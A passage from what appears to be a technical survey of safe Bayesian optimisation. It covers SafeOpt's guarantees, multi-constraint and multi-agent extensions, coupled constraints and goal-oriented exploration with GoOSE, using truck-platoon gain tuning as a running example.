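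Some methods guarantee safety only round by round. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* uses sets modelled on SafeOpt's, but its safety theorem applies to each round separately. Extending such a guarantee to the whole run requires dividing the allowed failure probability δ among the rounds. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) did this for a competing method, constrained expected improvement. With δ = 0.1 and 100 rounds, the method was allowed a failure probability of only 0.001 per round, which made it so cautious that it did not find the optimum.

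### The reachable set and the main theorem

An algorithm that never tries an unsafe gain cannot promise to find the global optimum, so Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best gain it could hope to certify. Suppose that the truck can learn the score of any safe gain to within ε. From a set S of safe gains, it can then certify

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x' in D : f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x') ≥ h for some x in S}.

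Applying this operator to S_0 repeatedly until nothing more is added gives the reachable safe set R̄_ε(S_0). In the example, this set consists of gains 1 to 6 for ε = 0.1. For ε = 0.2 it consists of only gains 1 to 5, because reaching gain 6 from gain 5 requires 0.65 − ε to be at least 0.5.

The benchmark f*_ε is the highest score of any gain in R̄_ε(S_0). In the example, it is 1.10; gain 10 would score 1.40 but is outside this set. The recommendation x̂_t is the gain in S_t with the highest lower bound.

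The theorem assumes that f is L-Lipschitz with squared RKHS norm at most B, that the noise is bounded and has mean zero given the past, and that the seed set is non-empty and safe. With β_t = b_t² from the 2009 formula of Srinivas and colleagues, the following two claims hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- f(x_t) ≥ h in every round t ≥ 1.
- f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε in every round t ≥ t*.

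Here t* is the smallest positive integer with

t* / (β_{t*} γ_{t*}) ≥ C₁ (|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1) / ε², where C₁ = 8 / ln(1 + σ⁻²).

The first claim holds from the first trial, so stopping early reduces performance but not safety. The second claim may not apply for a very long time. With six reachable gains, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the right side is about 1,213. If γ stays at 10 and the multiplier at 6.3, as in the previous section, t* is about 480,000 rounds. With the 2009 formula's multiplier of 1,148, t* is about 16 billion rounds. The ten-gain search settled on its answer after ten rounds, but no proof supports the multiplier it used.

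SafeOpt runs without using ε, but a user can stop it as soon as the interval of every expander and potential maximiser is at most ε wide. The second claim then holds for the recommendation. In the example with ε = 0.2, this happens after round 12, when the truck has driven four times with gain 3.

Reaching the other side of a dip requires a safe backup controller, which SafeOpt does not assume. *GoSafe* (2021), which concerns robots, monitors the system's state during a trial and switches to the backup if danger is near. The robot can therefore try settings that might be unsafe and discover safe regions that are cut off from the seed. A truck could do the same by returning to gain 4 when a gap begins to close, if this still prevents a collision.

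### Why the search reaches the benchmark

The 2018 StageOpt paper gives the second proof step by step for a close relative of SafeOpt. The proof starts with a stretch of rounds in which the safe set does not grow. During this stretch, gains can leave the sets of expanders and potential maximisers but cannot enter them, and no interval gets wider, so the width of the interval that SafeOpt picks never increases.

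The interval at the chosen gain also has to shrink, because trials at uncertain points are informative. A reading at a gain with posterior variance s² adds ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) to the information collected, and the total after t rounds cannot exceed γ_t. The interval at the chosen gain is at most 2b_t standard deviations wide, so after T rounds in which the safe set does not grow, the interval's squared width is at most C₁ β_t γ_t / T. Once T reaches C₁ β_t γ_t / ε², every candidate's interval is at most ε wide.

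Now suppose part of R̄_ε(S_0) is still missing from the safe set. Then some gain x in the safe set and some gain x' outside it satisfy f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x') ≥ h. The upper bound at x is at least f(x), so x is an expander and its interval is at most ε wide. The lower bound at x is therefore at least f(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x'. So the safe set must keep growing until it contains all of R̄_ε(S_0).

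A lower bound never certifies more points as safe than the true score would, so the safe set S_t always stays inside R̄_0(S_0). Because R̄_0(S_0) is finite, S_t can grow only a limited number of times, and each growth takes at most T rounds. The limit on the number of growths gives the factor |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1 in the theorem.

It remains to show that the recommendation scores at most ε below x*, the best gain in R̄_ε(S_0). If x* is still a potential maximiser, its interval is at most ε wide, so its lower bound is at least f(x*) − ε. The recommendation has the highest lower bound, so its score is also at least f(x*) − ε. If x* is no longer a potential maximiser, its upper bound is below the recommendation's lower bound, so the recommendation scores higher than x*.

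### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other algorithms. GP-UCB always tries the point with the highest upper bound and ignores safety. Safe-UCB is a heuristic that tries the point with the highest upper bound among those that SafeOpt's rule certifies as safe.

The first test used 100 random functions drawn from a GP on a 50 × 50 grid, with 100 runs per function, each starting from a random safe seed and lasting 100 rounds. The estimate of L came from the slopes of several sampled functions. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the reachable optimum than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck because it doesn't favour low-scoring points at the edge of the safe set, even if better points lie beyond them. GP-UCB exceeded the reachable optimum because it could cross unsafe regions, and some of its trials were unsafe. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely sampled below the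 threshold.

The second test used MovieLens, which contains 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user's rating was below the average of all ratings. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, the first four suggestions from SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were all safe, but GP-UCB's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. Across users, SafeOpt explored slightly more films than Safe-UCB, and both very rarely made unsafe recommendations.

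The third test used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries. Each candidate was an arrangement of stimulating electrodes, described by four numbers, and the response had to stay above a threshold. GP-UCB soon violated this threshold, while the other two methods safely explored a large part of the reachable set and had almost the same average response.

In the tests, SafeOpt is much safer than GP-UCB, but most of this gain comes from the certification rule, which Safe-UCB also uses. The expanders make a clear difference only in the first test. SafeOpt also had good constants in these tests, because the random functions came from the same GP that the algorithm used, and for the rats the researchers fitted the kernel to 351 recorded stimulations. A clinic with a new patient would not have such data. Both real-data tests replayed stored responses, so a wrong certificate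 could not have put a person or animal at risk.

### Several constraints, and expansion before optimisation

A single function for both reward and safety is often a poor fit. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* gives the example of a controller with high gains, which may track its target closely on average but overshoot and exceed the limits of its motors. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, has an objective f and q separate safety functions g_1, …, g_q, each of which must stay at or above 0. A setting counts as safe only if the rule certifies it for every constraint, but the rule can use a different setting to certify each one. For example, it may use gain 4 to certify that gain 5 keeps a large enough gap, and gain 3 to certify that gain 5 does not brake too hard.

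The theorem has the same form with q constraints. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial satisfies all q constraints, and after enough rounds the recommendation is within ε of the reachable optimum. The proof treats the q + 1 functions as one larger function, so γ_t becomes γ_{(q+1)t} in the bound on the number of rounds.

The journal version, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, also covers contexts, which are conditions that affect the outcome but that the algorithm does not choose, such as a truck's load. Its guarantee holds for all contexts together, but only if each context that comes up already has at least one setting certified for it. If a truck arrives with a load for which no gain is certified, the algorithm has to stop and request input from an expert.

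SafeOpt-MC compares interval widths across all functions and tries the candidate with the widest one. This works badly if the functions have different scales. If fuel economy varies by tens of units and the gap by fractions of a metre, uncertainty about fuel will nearly always decide the next trial. StageOpt, the algorithm of Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, avoids the comparison by first trying only expanders and then running GP-UCB inside the safe set it has found. Another advantage is that the first stage needs no readings of the objective. The disadvantage is that StageOpt may spend trials mapping parts of the safe set that turn out not to matter. (GoOSE, a later algorithm, tests safety only where the optimiser wants to go.)

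StageOpt has one theorem for each stage. The first guarantees safety and full expansion, and the second guarantees a nearly optimal recommendation, each with probability 1 − δ. Both hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The constants contain two slips. With n safety functions, the interval formula should use δ/n. The theorems also bound the squared norm by B, while the formula needs a bound on the norm itself, so the intervals are too narrow if B is below 1.

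In simulations with safety functions a tenth as large as the objective, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good points sooner. The researchers then used a preference-based version to choose electrode patterns for one patient with tetraplegia, in 564 trials over ten weeks. No pattern was unsafe, and after about 400 trials the results were clearly better than those from the physicians' best choice. But the model assumes that the patient's response to each pattern does not change. If the patient's grip improved during that time, some of the gain may have come from recovery or practice.

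### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L is hard to know in practice, and the GP already makes predictions at untried gains. Sui and colleagues therefore note in the 2015 paper that the algorithm can also certify x' directly if l_t(x') ≥ h. They keep a version of the theorem for the combined rule, in which |D|, the size of the whole domain, replaces the factor |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* drops the Lipschitz rule altogether.

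Safety then follows from the confidence event, but expanders need a new definition. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues imagine a noiseless reading at x that equals the upper bound there, update the GP with it, and check whether a new gain passes the test. Tokmak and colleagues keep the old formula but replace L · d(x, x') with the function's norm times the kernel distance, so they need a bound on the norm but no separate L.

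The second claim of the theorem is harder to extend to the case without L, because R̄_ε(S_0) describes what a truck can certify with L and is no longer the right benchmark. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) use the GP to define a new one. They consider every data set that keeps the true constraint inside its intervals and leaves an error of at most ε on the current safe set. A gain is reachable in one step if the GP certifies it under all of these data sets. Repeating this step gives their reachable set. They prove that, on a finite domain, their algorithm certifies this whole set after finitely many rounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

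Their algorithm also chooses its trials differently. SafeOpt looks for wide intervals near the edge of the safe set, but a trial there can reveal little. If readings at one end of the range are very noisy, for example, the intervals there stay wide because each trial adds little information. Their algorithm instead computes how much a reading at a safe gain x is expected to reduce the uncertainty about whether any other gain z is safe. A second score measures how much a reading would reveal about the best safe value, and the algorithm tries the gain with the highest score of either kind.

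On random functions drawn from a GP, the new method and SafeOpt did about equally well. The new method did better in four and six dimensions when the noise differed between regions. It also did better on a function that comes very close to the threshold before rising to its optimum. SafeOpt got through the region near the threshold quickly only if L was neither too high nor too low. In that comparison, SafeOpt certified points with the GP alone, so L affected only its choice of expanders.

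Without L, the certificate depends entirely on the confidence intervals being valid. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications fix the multiplier at a value such as 2 or 3. With a fixed multiplier, the algorithm still uses SafeOpt's sets, but the theorem's probability of 1 − δ no longer applies.

### A bound on the cost of learning

SafeOpt's theorem covers the final recommendation but not how well the truck performs while it learns. Cumulative regret measures performance during learning by adding up how far each trial's score falls short of the benchmark. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, prove the first bound for safe GP optimisation under which the average regret per round tends to zero. They make the Bayesian assumption that the objective f and the constraint g are random draws from GPs.

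Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, spends T' rounds on random trials from the seed set. After that it always tries the point with the highest upper bound on f among those whose lower bound on g is at least h. The benchmark is the best point with g(x) ≥ h + ε anywhere in the domain, including beyond a dip. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the regret after T rounds is at most

V · T' + √(C₁ T β_T γ_T),

where V limits how much f can vary over the domain. Safety depends only on the confidence event, so it still holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

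The bound holds because the benchmark point x* is already certified when the second phase begins. If g(x*) ≥ h + ε, the lower confidence bound at x* is at least h + ε minus the width of the confidence interval there, so x* is certified once that width is at most ε. The first phase must therefore narrow the interval at x* to ε using only trials in the seed set, which is distant from x*.

This is possible if g has a simple form. If g is a quadratic function of one gain, accurate readings at three different gains determine it everywhere, so the truck can certify the far side of a dip without crossing it. This is slow if the seeds are close together. In one example, the constraint is linear in a gain between 0 and 1, the kernel is (1 + xx')/2, σ = ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the horizon is 500,000 rounds. The first phase that the theorem prescribes then takes about 5,500 rounds if the seeds are 0 and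 1, and about 470,000 if they are 0.3 and 0.4.

For the squared-exponential kernel with d inputs, the seed set must contain on the order of (d + ln(T/ε))^d points. With four trucks, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 30,000, up to a constant factor. If each truck has ten candidate gains, there are only 10,000 joint actions, so knowing that many safe ones in advance would leave little to explore.

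The simulations show the same dependence on the seeds. With 100 possible actions, SGP-UCB did poorly when it started with 10 or fewer safe ones, but beat SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt when it started with 21 to 25.

Amani and colleagues also argue that SafeOpt's rule of trying the most uncertain point makes regret grow linearly with the number of rounds. Their example applies the rule to the whole safe set, whereas SafeOpt applies it only to expanders and potential maximisers, and poor choices eventually drop out of both, as gains 2 and 4 did above. Regret does grow linearly if the best point lies outside the reachable set, because SafeOpt then loses at least a fixed amount in every round compared with that point.

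Other assumptions about shape can replace a rich seed set. Losalka and Scarlett, in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, prove a regret bound for functions that are monotone in one input and so cannot dip and then recover along that input.

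## Why choices that are safe separately can be unsafe together

Under a coupled constraint, a certificate for one truck's new gain holds only while the other trucks keep the gains it was based on.

Two trucks are enough to show what goes wrong. Let a1 and a2, each between 0 and 1, be how far each truck has moved from its present gain towards a more aggressive one. Suppose the score is

f(a1, a2) = 1 − 0.7a1 − 0.7a2, with h = 0.

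The current setting (0, 0) scores 1. If either truck moves to 1 alone, the score falls to 0.3, which is still safe, but if both move to 1, it falls to −0.4, which is unsafe.

Now let each truck run SafeOpt on its own gain and assume that the other stays at 0. Even if both know their own scores exactly, both certify a move to 1, and the trial is unsafe if they move in the same round. Narrower intervals or a smaller δ would not prevent this, because no interval was wrong. The team has a margin of 1 above the threshold, each move uses 0.7 of it, and each truck counts the whole margin as its own. (A separable constraint avoids the problem: on the hazard map of Prajapat and colleagues, a location is safe or unsafe wherever the other agents are.)

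Coupling can also make moves that are unsafe separately safe together. With f(a1, a2) = 1 − 1.4|a1 − a2|, the trucks score 1 if both stay at 0 or both move to 1, but −0.4 if only one moves. If 0 and 1 are the only choices, the trucks can reach (1, 1) safely only by moving together. This is the matching example below.

### A coordinator certifies the joint action

A coordinator that sees every choice can run SafeOpt with the whole list (a1, …, aN) as its input. The theorem still applies unchanged, because it requires only a finite set of candidates and a distance between them, and Sui and colleagues allow any distance. With the summed distance |a1 − a1'| + |a2 − a2'|, the first example has L = 0.7. Once the lower bound at (0, 0) reaches 0.9, the coordinator can certify (1, 0.2), because 0.9 − 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.06. It can never certify (1, 1) while its intervals are valid.

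The assumptions about L and B must now hold for f as a function of all the agents' choices, and every agent must carry out its part. In the matching example, the coordinator may correctly certify (1, 1) as safe, but if one truck misses the message and stays at 0, the trial scores −0.4. If messages can get lost, the coordinator must also certify every joint action that a lost message could produce.

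The main drawback is the size of the search. Eight trucks, each choosing among ten gains, have 10⁸ joint actions. If half of these are reachable, SafeOpt's bound on the number of rounds rises from the earlier 480,000 to more than three trillion, even if the information gain stays the same.

That is a worst-case bound, but computation is also a problem. To find the expanders, SafeOpt compares safe joint actions with uncertified ones. If half of the joint actions are safe, there are 2.5 × 10¹⁵ pairs. A coarser grid has fewer points, but the steps between them are longer and need a larger margin to certify. When Tokmak and colleagues let eight simulated agents all communicate with one another, the grid had to be so coarse that the agents failed to explore.

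### One agent moves at a time

If one truck changes its gain while the others hold theirs, it faces a single-truck problem. It may switch to any gain for which the lower bound, computed with the other trucks' current gains, is at least h. In the first example, if truck 1 moves to 1, truck 2's old certificate no longer applies, and a new calculation allows truck 2 to move only as far as 0.43. With eight trucks and ten gains each, one full cycle of turns covers only 80 candidates.

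*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), by Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, introduces SafeLineBO, which searches in this way to avoid the grid. They say the grid makes SafeOpt difficult to apply with more than three inputs. SafeLineBO draws a line through the best point so far, runs SafeOpt along it, and then draws another line through the new best point. The lines can have random directions or run parallel to the axes. When a line is parallel to an axis, one agent in the team moves and the others wait.

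Every trial is safe under SafeOpt's assumptions. The researchers tuned up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser. In a test of the safe version, the pulse energy stayed above its limit, but they could not include the limit on electron losses because the monitoring system was unavailable. The laser returns a measurement in less than a second, which makes long searches practical. Wang and colleagues point out that line searches may need hundreds or thousands of trials, which is often unrealistic on physical control systems.

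The agents can keep one GP over joint actions, so that a single confidence event covers all turns. Kirschner and colleagues also allow a separate model for each line. A truck's model then doesn't need the other trucks' gains, as long as they stay fixed during its turn. But with separate models, each turn has its own confidence event, so the team has to divide δ among the turns.

Taking turns can prevent the team from reaching the best safe point. Kirschner and colleagues note that their method can fail on a U-shaped safe set where SafeOpt would succeed. If the safe set is convex, a straight safe path to the optimum always exists, but a team that only moves parallel to the axes can still get stuck. Suppose the two trucks keep the first constraint but maximise a separate reward, a1 + 2a2. Truck 1 moves first and goes to 1, then truck 2 goes to 0.43, for a reward of 1.86. The best safe joint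 action is (0.43, 1), with a reward of 2.43. Truck 2 cannot safely go any further, and truck 1 would lower the reward by moving back. About one in ten random lines through this point leads to a better safe point, but the trucks would have to move along it together.

The trucks are stuck at a Nash equilibrium, a joint action where no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove that a turn-taking algorithm ends at an approximate Nash equilibrium, which need not be the best joint policy. Their agents act over several steps. When one agent improves its own policy, a shared function called the potential rises by as much as that agent's reward. In each iteration, every agent works out its best safe change while the others keep their policies, and only the agent with the largest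 improvement makes its change. Each change raises the potential by at least a minimum amount, and the potential is bounded, so the process has to stop.

To explore safely in this proof, each agent must be able to find a reply that stays within the limit by at least a fixed margin c, whatever safe policies the others follow. The first two-truck example satisfies this with c = 0.3, because a truck that returns to 0 always leaves a score of at least 0.3.

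Alatur and colleagues limit only the expected cost, though, which is much weaker than requiring every trial to be safe. In one of their simulations, two agents cross a grid with an expected cost limit of 0.1, where each collision costs 1. The policies the agents settle on satisfy the limit but lead to a collision in one run out of ten.

### Dividing the margin

If eight trucks take turns, they need eight rounds for each to move once. They can all move in the same round if each stays within its own share of the margin. The rule below is derived from SafeOpt's certification rule and is not a published theorem.

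Let a be a joint action with lower bound l_t(a), and let f be L-Lipschitz in the summed distance. SafeOpt certifies another joint action a' if

l_t(a) − L · (|a1' − a1| + … + |aN' − aN|) ≥ h.

Give each agent i a radius r_i and let it choose anything within r_i of its present choice. The summed distance is then at most r_1 + … + r_N, so every combination of choices is safe if

r_1 + … + r_N ≤ (l_t(a) − h) / L.

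The rule relies on the same confidence event as SafeOpt, so all trials are safe together with probability at least 1 − δ. No agent needs to know what the others choose in the current round.

If (0, 0) is known to score 1, the right side is 1/0.7 = 1.43, and an equal split gives each truck a radius of 0.71. An equal split can't allow a larger radius, because f(0.71, 0.71) is already almost 0. With eight trucks and a score of 1 − 0.7(a1 + … + a8), each radius is only 0.18.

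The loss is larger than the radii suggest. Suppose each truck can choose 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1:

| Trucks | Radius of each truck | Joint actions the rule allows | Joint actions that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 64 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 256 | 2,920 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 256 | 318,450 |

Rounding accounts for some of this. If six of the eight trucks get a radius of 0.2 and the other two get 0.1, the rule allows 2,916 joint actions, still less than 1% of the safe ones. Most safe joint actions have one or two trucks far from 0 and the rest close to it. A rule that fixes each truck's range in advance cannot allow all of these, because it would then also allow several trucks to be far from 0 at once.

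The same limit applies to shields, which are filters that block unsafe actions in reinforcement learning. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method that starts from a safe joint action and enlarges each agent's set of permitted actions only while every combination stays safe. The paper notes that the resulting shield excludes joint actions that are safe only in combination. In the matching example, permitting both trucks to choose 0 or 1 would also permit (1, 0), so the shield has to exclude either (0, 0) or (1, 1). *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites another method, which uses a logic solver to decide whether suitable sets of permitted actions exist. Both methods start from a central set of safe joint actions, whereas agents with a GP have to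 learn that set as they go.

Knowing how strongly each truck affects the score lets the trucks use the margin better. Let L_i be an upper bound on how fast f changes when only truck i's choice changes. The condition then becomes L_1 r_1 + … + L_N r_N ≤ l_t(a) − h. A truck with L_i = 0.1 uses about as much of the margin by moving all the way to 1 as a truck with L_i = 0.7 uses by moving to 0.14.

The radii are always measured from the joint action a, so moving does not extend the range of gains the trucks can safely try. To continue from a new joint action, they need a lower bound on its score. All the trucks receive the same score, so they can get this bound by holding their new gains for an agreed number of runs and averaging the readings, even if they don't know each other's gains. The radii grow if the new score is higher, but if it is close to the threshold, the trucks have to go back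 before they can explore further.

### Structure that makes the joint problem smaller

The first example is a sum of one function per truck, and this makes it much easier to learn. For any such sum,

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.4.

Three safe trials are therefore enough to show that the fourth joint action is unsafe. A GP with an additive kernel, k((a1, a2), (a1', a2')) = k_1(a1, a1') + k_2(a2, a2'), makes this inference automatically. With one reading at each of the three points and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate for (1, 1) has a standard error of about 0.17.

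The same inference is dangerous if the trucks interact. Suppose f = 1 − 0.2a1 − 0.2a2 − a1a2. If either truck moves to 1 alone, the score is 0.8, so the additive formula predicts 0.6 for (1, 1), but the true score is −0.4. With enough readings at the other three points, the additive GP would have a narrow confidence interval near 0.6 and would certify (1, 1) as safe, even though the trucks crash there.

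Wang and colleagues let the user add components to the kernel for pairs, triples and larger groups of gains. Eight gains have 28 pairs and 255 groups of all sizes, and the kernel's advantage shrinks as it includes more groups. In their experiment, they tuned six gains of a motor controller without violating the hard limit on its signals.

Wang and colleagues also give a number of trials that is enough to explore the reachable region. Their proof covers this region with a grid of trials, so the number grows exponentially with the number of gains even when the kernel is additive. For a kernel with amplitude 1, a region one length-scale wide in each direction and a target standard deviation of 0.1 with noise-free readings, the formula gives 10 trials for one gain, 225 for two and about 500 billion for eight. Fewer may be enough in practice, as the example with three trials suggests.

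Another kind of structure helps when the agents are interchangeable. Under the mean-field assumption, an agent's payoff depends on its own action and on how many agents choose each action, but not on which agents they are. Eight agents with ten choices each have 10⁸ joint actions but only 24,310 possible sets of counts. *Mean-Field Bayesian Optimisation* (Steinberg, Ziomek and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to prove a regret bound that does not depend on the number of agents.

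Their mean-field bound depends on the number of available actions instead of the number of agents. With a squared-exponential kernel and M agents of one type choosing among n scalar actions, the exponent of log T is M for ordinary GP-UCB and n + 1 for the mean-field version. With ten actions, the mean-field bound is better only for teams of more than 11 agents, so it would be no better for eight trucks. In their largest experiment, a central controller distributed 20,000 simulated taxis over up to 394 blocks of Manhattan. After 250 rounds, its distribution was much closer to the real demand than that of a leading method for high-dimensional problems.

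Steinberg and colleagues include no safety constraint in their problem, algorithm or theorem, although Tokmak and colleagues call the method safe. The algorithm chooses the distribution of actions with the highest average upper bound.

If the constraint also depended only on the counts, a coordinator could run SafeOpt on the 24,310 possible counts, but the agents would then have to produce exactly the counts it certified. Suppose eight trucks each choose 0 or 1 and have the score 1 − 0.7(a1 + … + a8), so that at most one of them may choose 1. If each truck independently chooses 1 with probability 1/8, one truck does so on average, but two or more do in 26% of rounds. The coordinator therefore has to specify which truck chooses 1.

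*Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2023) imposes the safety constraint h(μ) ≥ C at every step, where μ is the distribution of the agents' states, h is a known function and C is the threshold. For example, h can measure how evenly a fleet of taxis covers a city. The algorithm has to learn how the vehicles move, and it uses confidence bounds on this motion to satisfy the constraint with high probability.

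The model assumes infinitely many identical agents, and its safety constraint applies to the distribution of the whole fleet. A collision between two taxis barely changes that distribution, so the constraint cannot rule it out. The assumption of identical agents also does not suit a platoon, where swapping the gains of two trucks leaves the distribution unchanged but can change the gaps between vehicles.

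### Limiting the total violation

Methods that limit the total violation also exist for coupled constraints. *Multi-Agent Bayesian Optimization with Coupled Black-Box and Affine Constraints* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) considers N agents that minimise the sum of their costs f_i(x_i) subject to g_1(x_1) + … + g_N(x_N) ≤ 0. Each agent can measure its own f_i and g_i. The first two-truck constraint has this form, with g_i(a_i) = 0.7a_i − 0.5.

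The agents coordinate through a shared penalty weight on the constraint. In each round, every agent picks the choice that minimises its estimated cost plus the weight times its estimated g_i, using the lower confidence bound for both estimates. A coordinator adds up the estimates of g_i, raises the weight if the total exceeds a slightly tightened limit, and lowers it otherwise. Each agent searches only its own choices, so computation grows linearly with the number of agents. The lower confidence bounds are optimistic estimates of the constraint, whereas SafeOpt uses worst-case estimates.

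Xu and colleagues measure violation by adding up the constraint value over all T rounds and counting only a positive total. They prove that, for a suitable tightening of the constraint and large enough T, this violation is exactly zero with high probability, while the average regret per round tends to zero. But a round well within the limit can offset one that breaks it.

In the two-truck example, suppose each truck's reward is a_i. Both trucks then choose 1 whenever the price is below 1/0.7 and 0 whenever it is above. Even when the trucks know all the functions exactly, the search keeps switching between (1, 1), which exceeds the limit by 0.4, and (0, 0), which is below it by 1. These amounts sum to about zero if five of every seven rounds are at (1, 1). The average reward is then 1.43, the same as for the best safe joint action, so the method has no measured regret or total violation even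 though 71% of the runs are unsafe.

Xu and colleagues give a similar example with a single agent, in which a third of the rounds are unsafe. They also prove that, under extra conditions, the total violation grows more slowly than T even when safe rounds do not offset unsafe ones. One condition is that every unsafe joint action has an objective value worse than that of the best safe one by at least a fixed amount. The method suits constraints that limit a total, such as the energy a group of buildings uses in a month.

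Penalising unsafe choices can also fail to separate them from safe ones. In an example from Alatur and colleagues, two agents each choose action 1 or 2. They earn 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 otherwise. The constraint function is 1 if both choose 2 and 0 otherwise, and its expected value may be at most 0.5. The penalty weight that solves the dual problem is 1. With this weight, both choosing 1 and both choosing 2 are worth 3 after the penalty, so an algorithm that relies on the weight may return the unsafe pair.

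When each agent can measure its own g_i, the team can also enforce the limit in every round. The coordinator gives each agent i a budget b_i, with the budgets summing to at most zero, and the agent uses only choices for which the upper confidence bound on g_i is at most b_i. This divides the margin as before, but needs no Lipschitz constant. If the two trucks know their g_i exactly, budgets of 0 let both go to 0.71, and budgets of 0.2 and −0.2 let one go to 1 and the other to 0.43. The trucks in the platoon of Tokmak and colleagues cannot use this method because they receive only one score for the whole run and cannot separate each truck's contribution.

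## SafeMaC, a team exploring one unknown hazard map

When drones survey a nature reserve, a storm is dangerous for any drone that enters it, wherever the others are. The drones can therefore pool what they learn about the storms, and each can still certify that its own moves are safe. SafeMaC, an algorithm by Prajapat and colleagues that extends the single-agent method GoOSE, uses this pooled information to let the team explore safely while it searches for the best places to hover.

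### GoOSE: testing safety only where it matters

SafeOpt may run many trials at the edge of the safe set even when the best point lies well inside it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause designed GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration) to avoid these unnecessary trials in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), which uses GoOSE as a baseline, calls SafeOpt's expansion of the safe set "undirected".

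GoOSE is an add-on for search methods that ignore safety. A point x is safe if q(x) ≥ 0, where q is a constraint function separate from the objective f. The search method, called the oracle, suggests where to sample f. If GoOSE can certify that the suggested point is safe, the agent samples f there. Otherwise the agent measures q at certified points until GoOSE can either certify the suggestion or rule it out. If GoOSE rules it out, the oracle makes another suggestion.

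GoOSE keeps two estimates of the safe set. They come from two operators, which use the lower and upper bounds on q and its Lipschitz constant L:

p_t(S) = {x in D : l_t(z) − L · d(x, z) ≥ 0 for some z in S}

o_t^ε(S) = {x in D : u_t(z) − ε − L · d(x, z) ≥ 0 for some z in S}

The operator p_t is SafeOpt's certification rule. The operator o_t^ε gives the points that would pass if q were as high as the data allow, less a margin ε. Without this margin, the agent could get stuck measuring a point whose value is barely high enough. In each round, GoOSE starts from the previous round's certified set and applies each operator repeatedly until it adds no new points. The results are the pessimistic safe set, where the agent may sample, and the optimistic safe set, from which the oracle may choose.

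In the ten-gain example, no gain could certify gain 7 after round 7, even by scoring at its own upper bound, so gain 7 is not in the optimistic set. Gains 8, 9 and 10 drop out with it, so the oracle could no longer suggest gain 10, although it is the best. A point that leaves the optimistic set may still be safe, but the agent cannot certify it from where it started.

A truck can switch from any gain to any other between runs, but a rover has to drive through the points in between. GoOSE describes the possible moves as a graph, with an edge from x to x' if the agent can get there in one move. It keeps a certified point only if the agent can reach it from the current safe set and return along certified points. This excludes, for example, the level floor of a crater that a rover can slide into but cannot climb out of, even though the floor itself is safe. GoOSE alternates between certifying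 points and checking for a way back until neither step changes the set.

The formulas in the appendix of *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* restrict only the return path to certified points. The outward path may run through any point in the graph, which does not match the paper's description. An implementation has to restrict both.

If the oracle suggests an uncertified point, GoOSE ranks all the uncertified points in the optimistic set, for example by distance to the suggestion. It then finds the highest-ranked point that a single good reading at a certified point could certify as safe. Among the certified points that could provide such a reading and still have an interval wider than ε, the agent measures q at the one with the widest interval.

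The theorem has the same form as SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, every point the agent visits is safe, and after a bounded number of measurements every point the oracle can still suggest is certified. The final certified set contains everything reachable with accuracy ε. This holds for any ranking, because after enough measurements at one point, its interval is narrower than ε and the agent never measures there again. The order of the measurements therefore does not affect the bound on the total. If the oracle never suggests anything near the edge of the safe set, the agent needs far fewer measurements than this bound allows.

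In GoOSE's main experiments, the task is to find a safe path to a goal. On 800 synthetic maps, GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer measurements to find a first path than an earlier method that explores without a goal. On 64 simulated rover missions over real Mars terrain, it needed 30% as many measurements as the earlier method. A competing method, SEO, needed 38% as many. SEO's exploration cost was much lower, at 0.7% of the earlier method's against 12.7% for GoOSE, but SEO cannot guarantee that it finds a path where one exists. In ordinary optimisation of random functions of one and two variables, GoOSE's average regret fell faster than SafeOpt's and StageOpt's.

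These results are about efficiency. In the tests, Turchetta and colleagues fixed the multiplier at 3 and used the confidence intervals without L to certify points, so the theorem's probability does not apply. For the Mars maps, they fitted the kernel to 1,000 measurements from each map, which a real mission would have to get from satellite images.

### The same operators on a racing car

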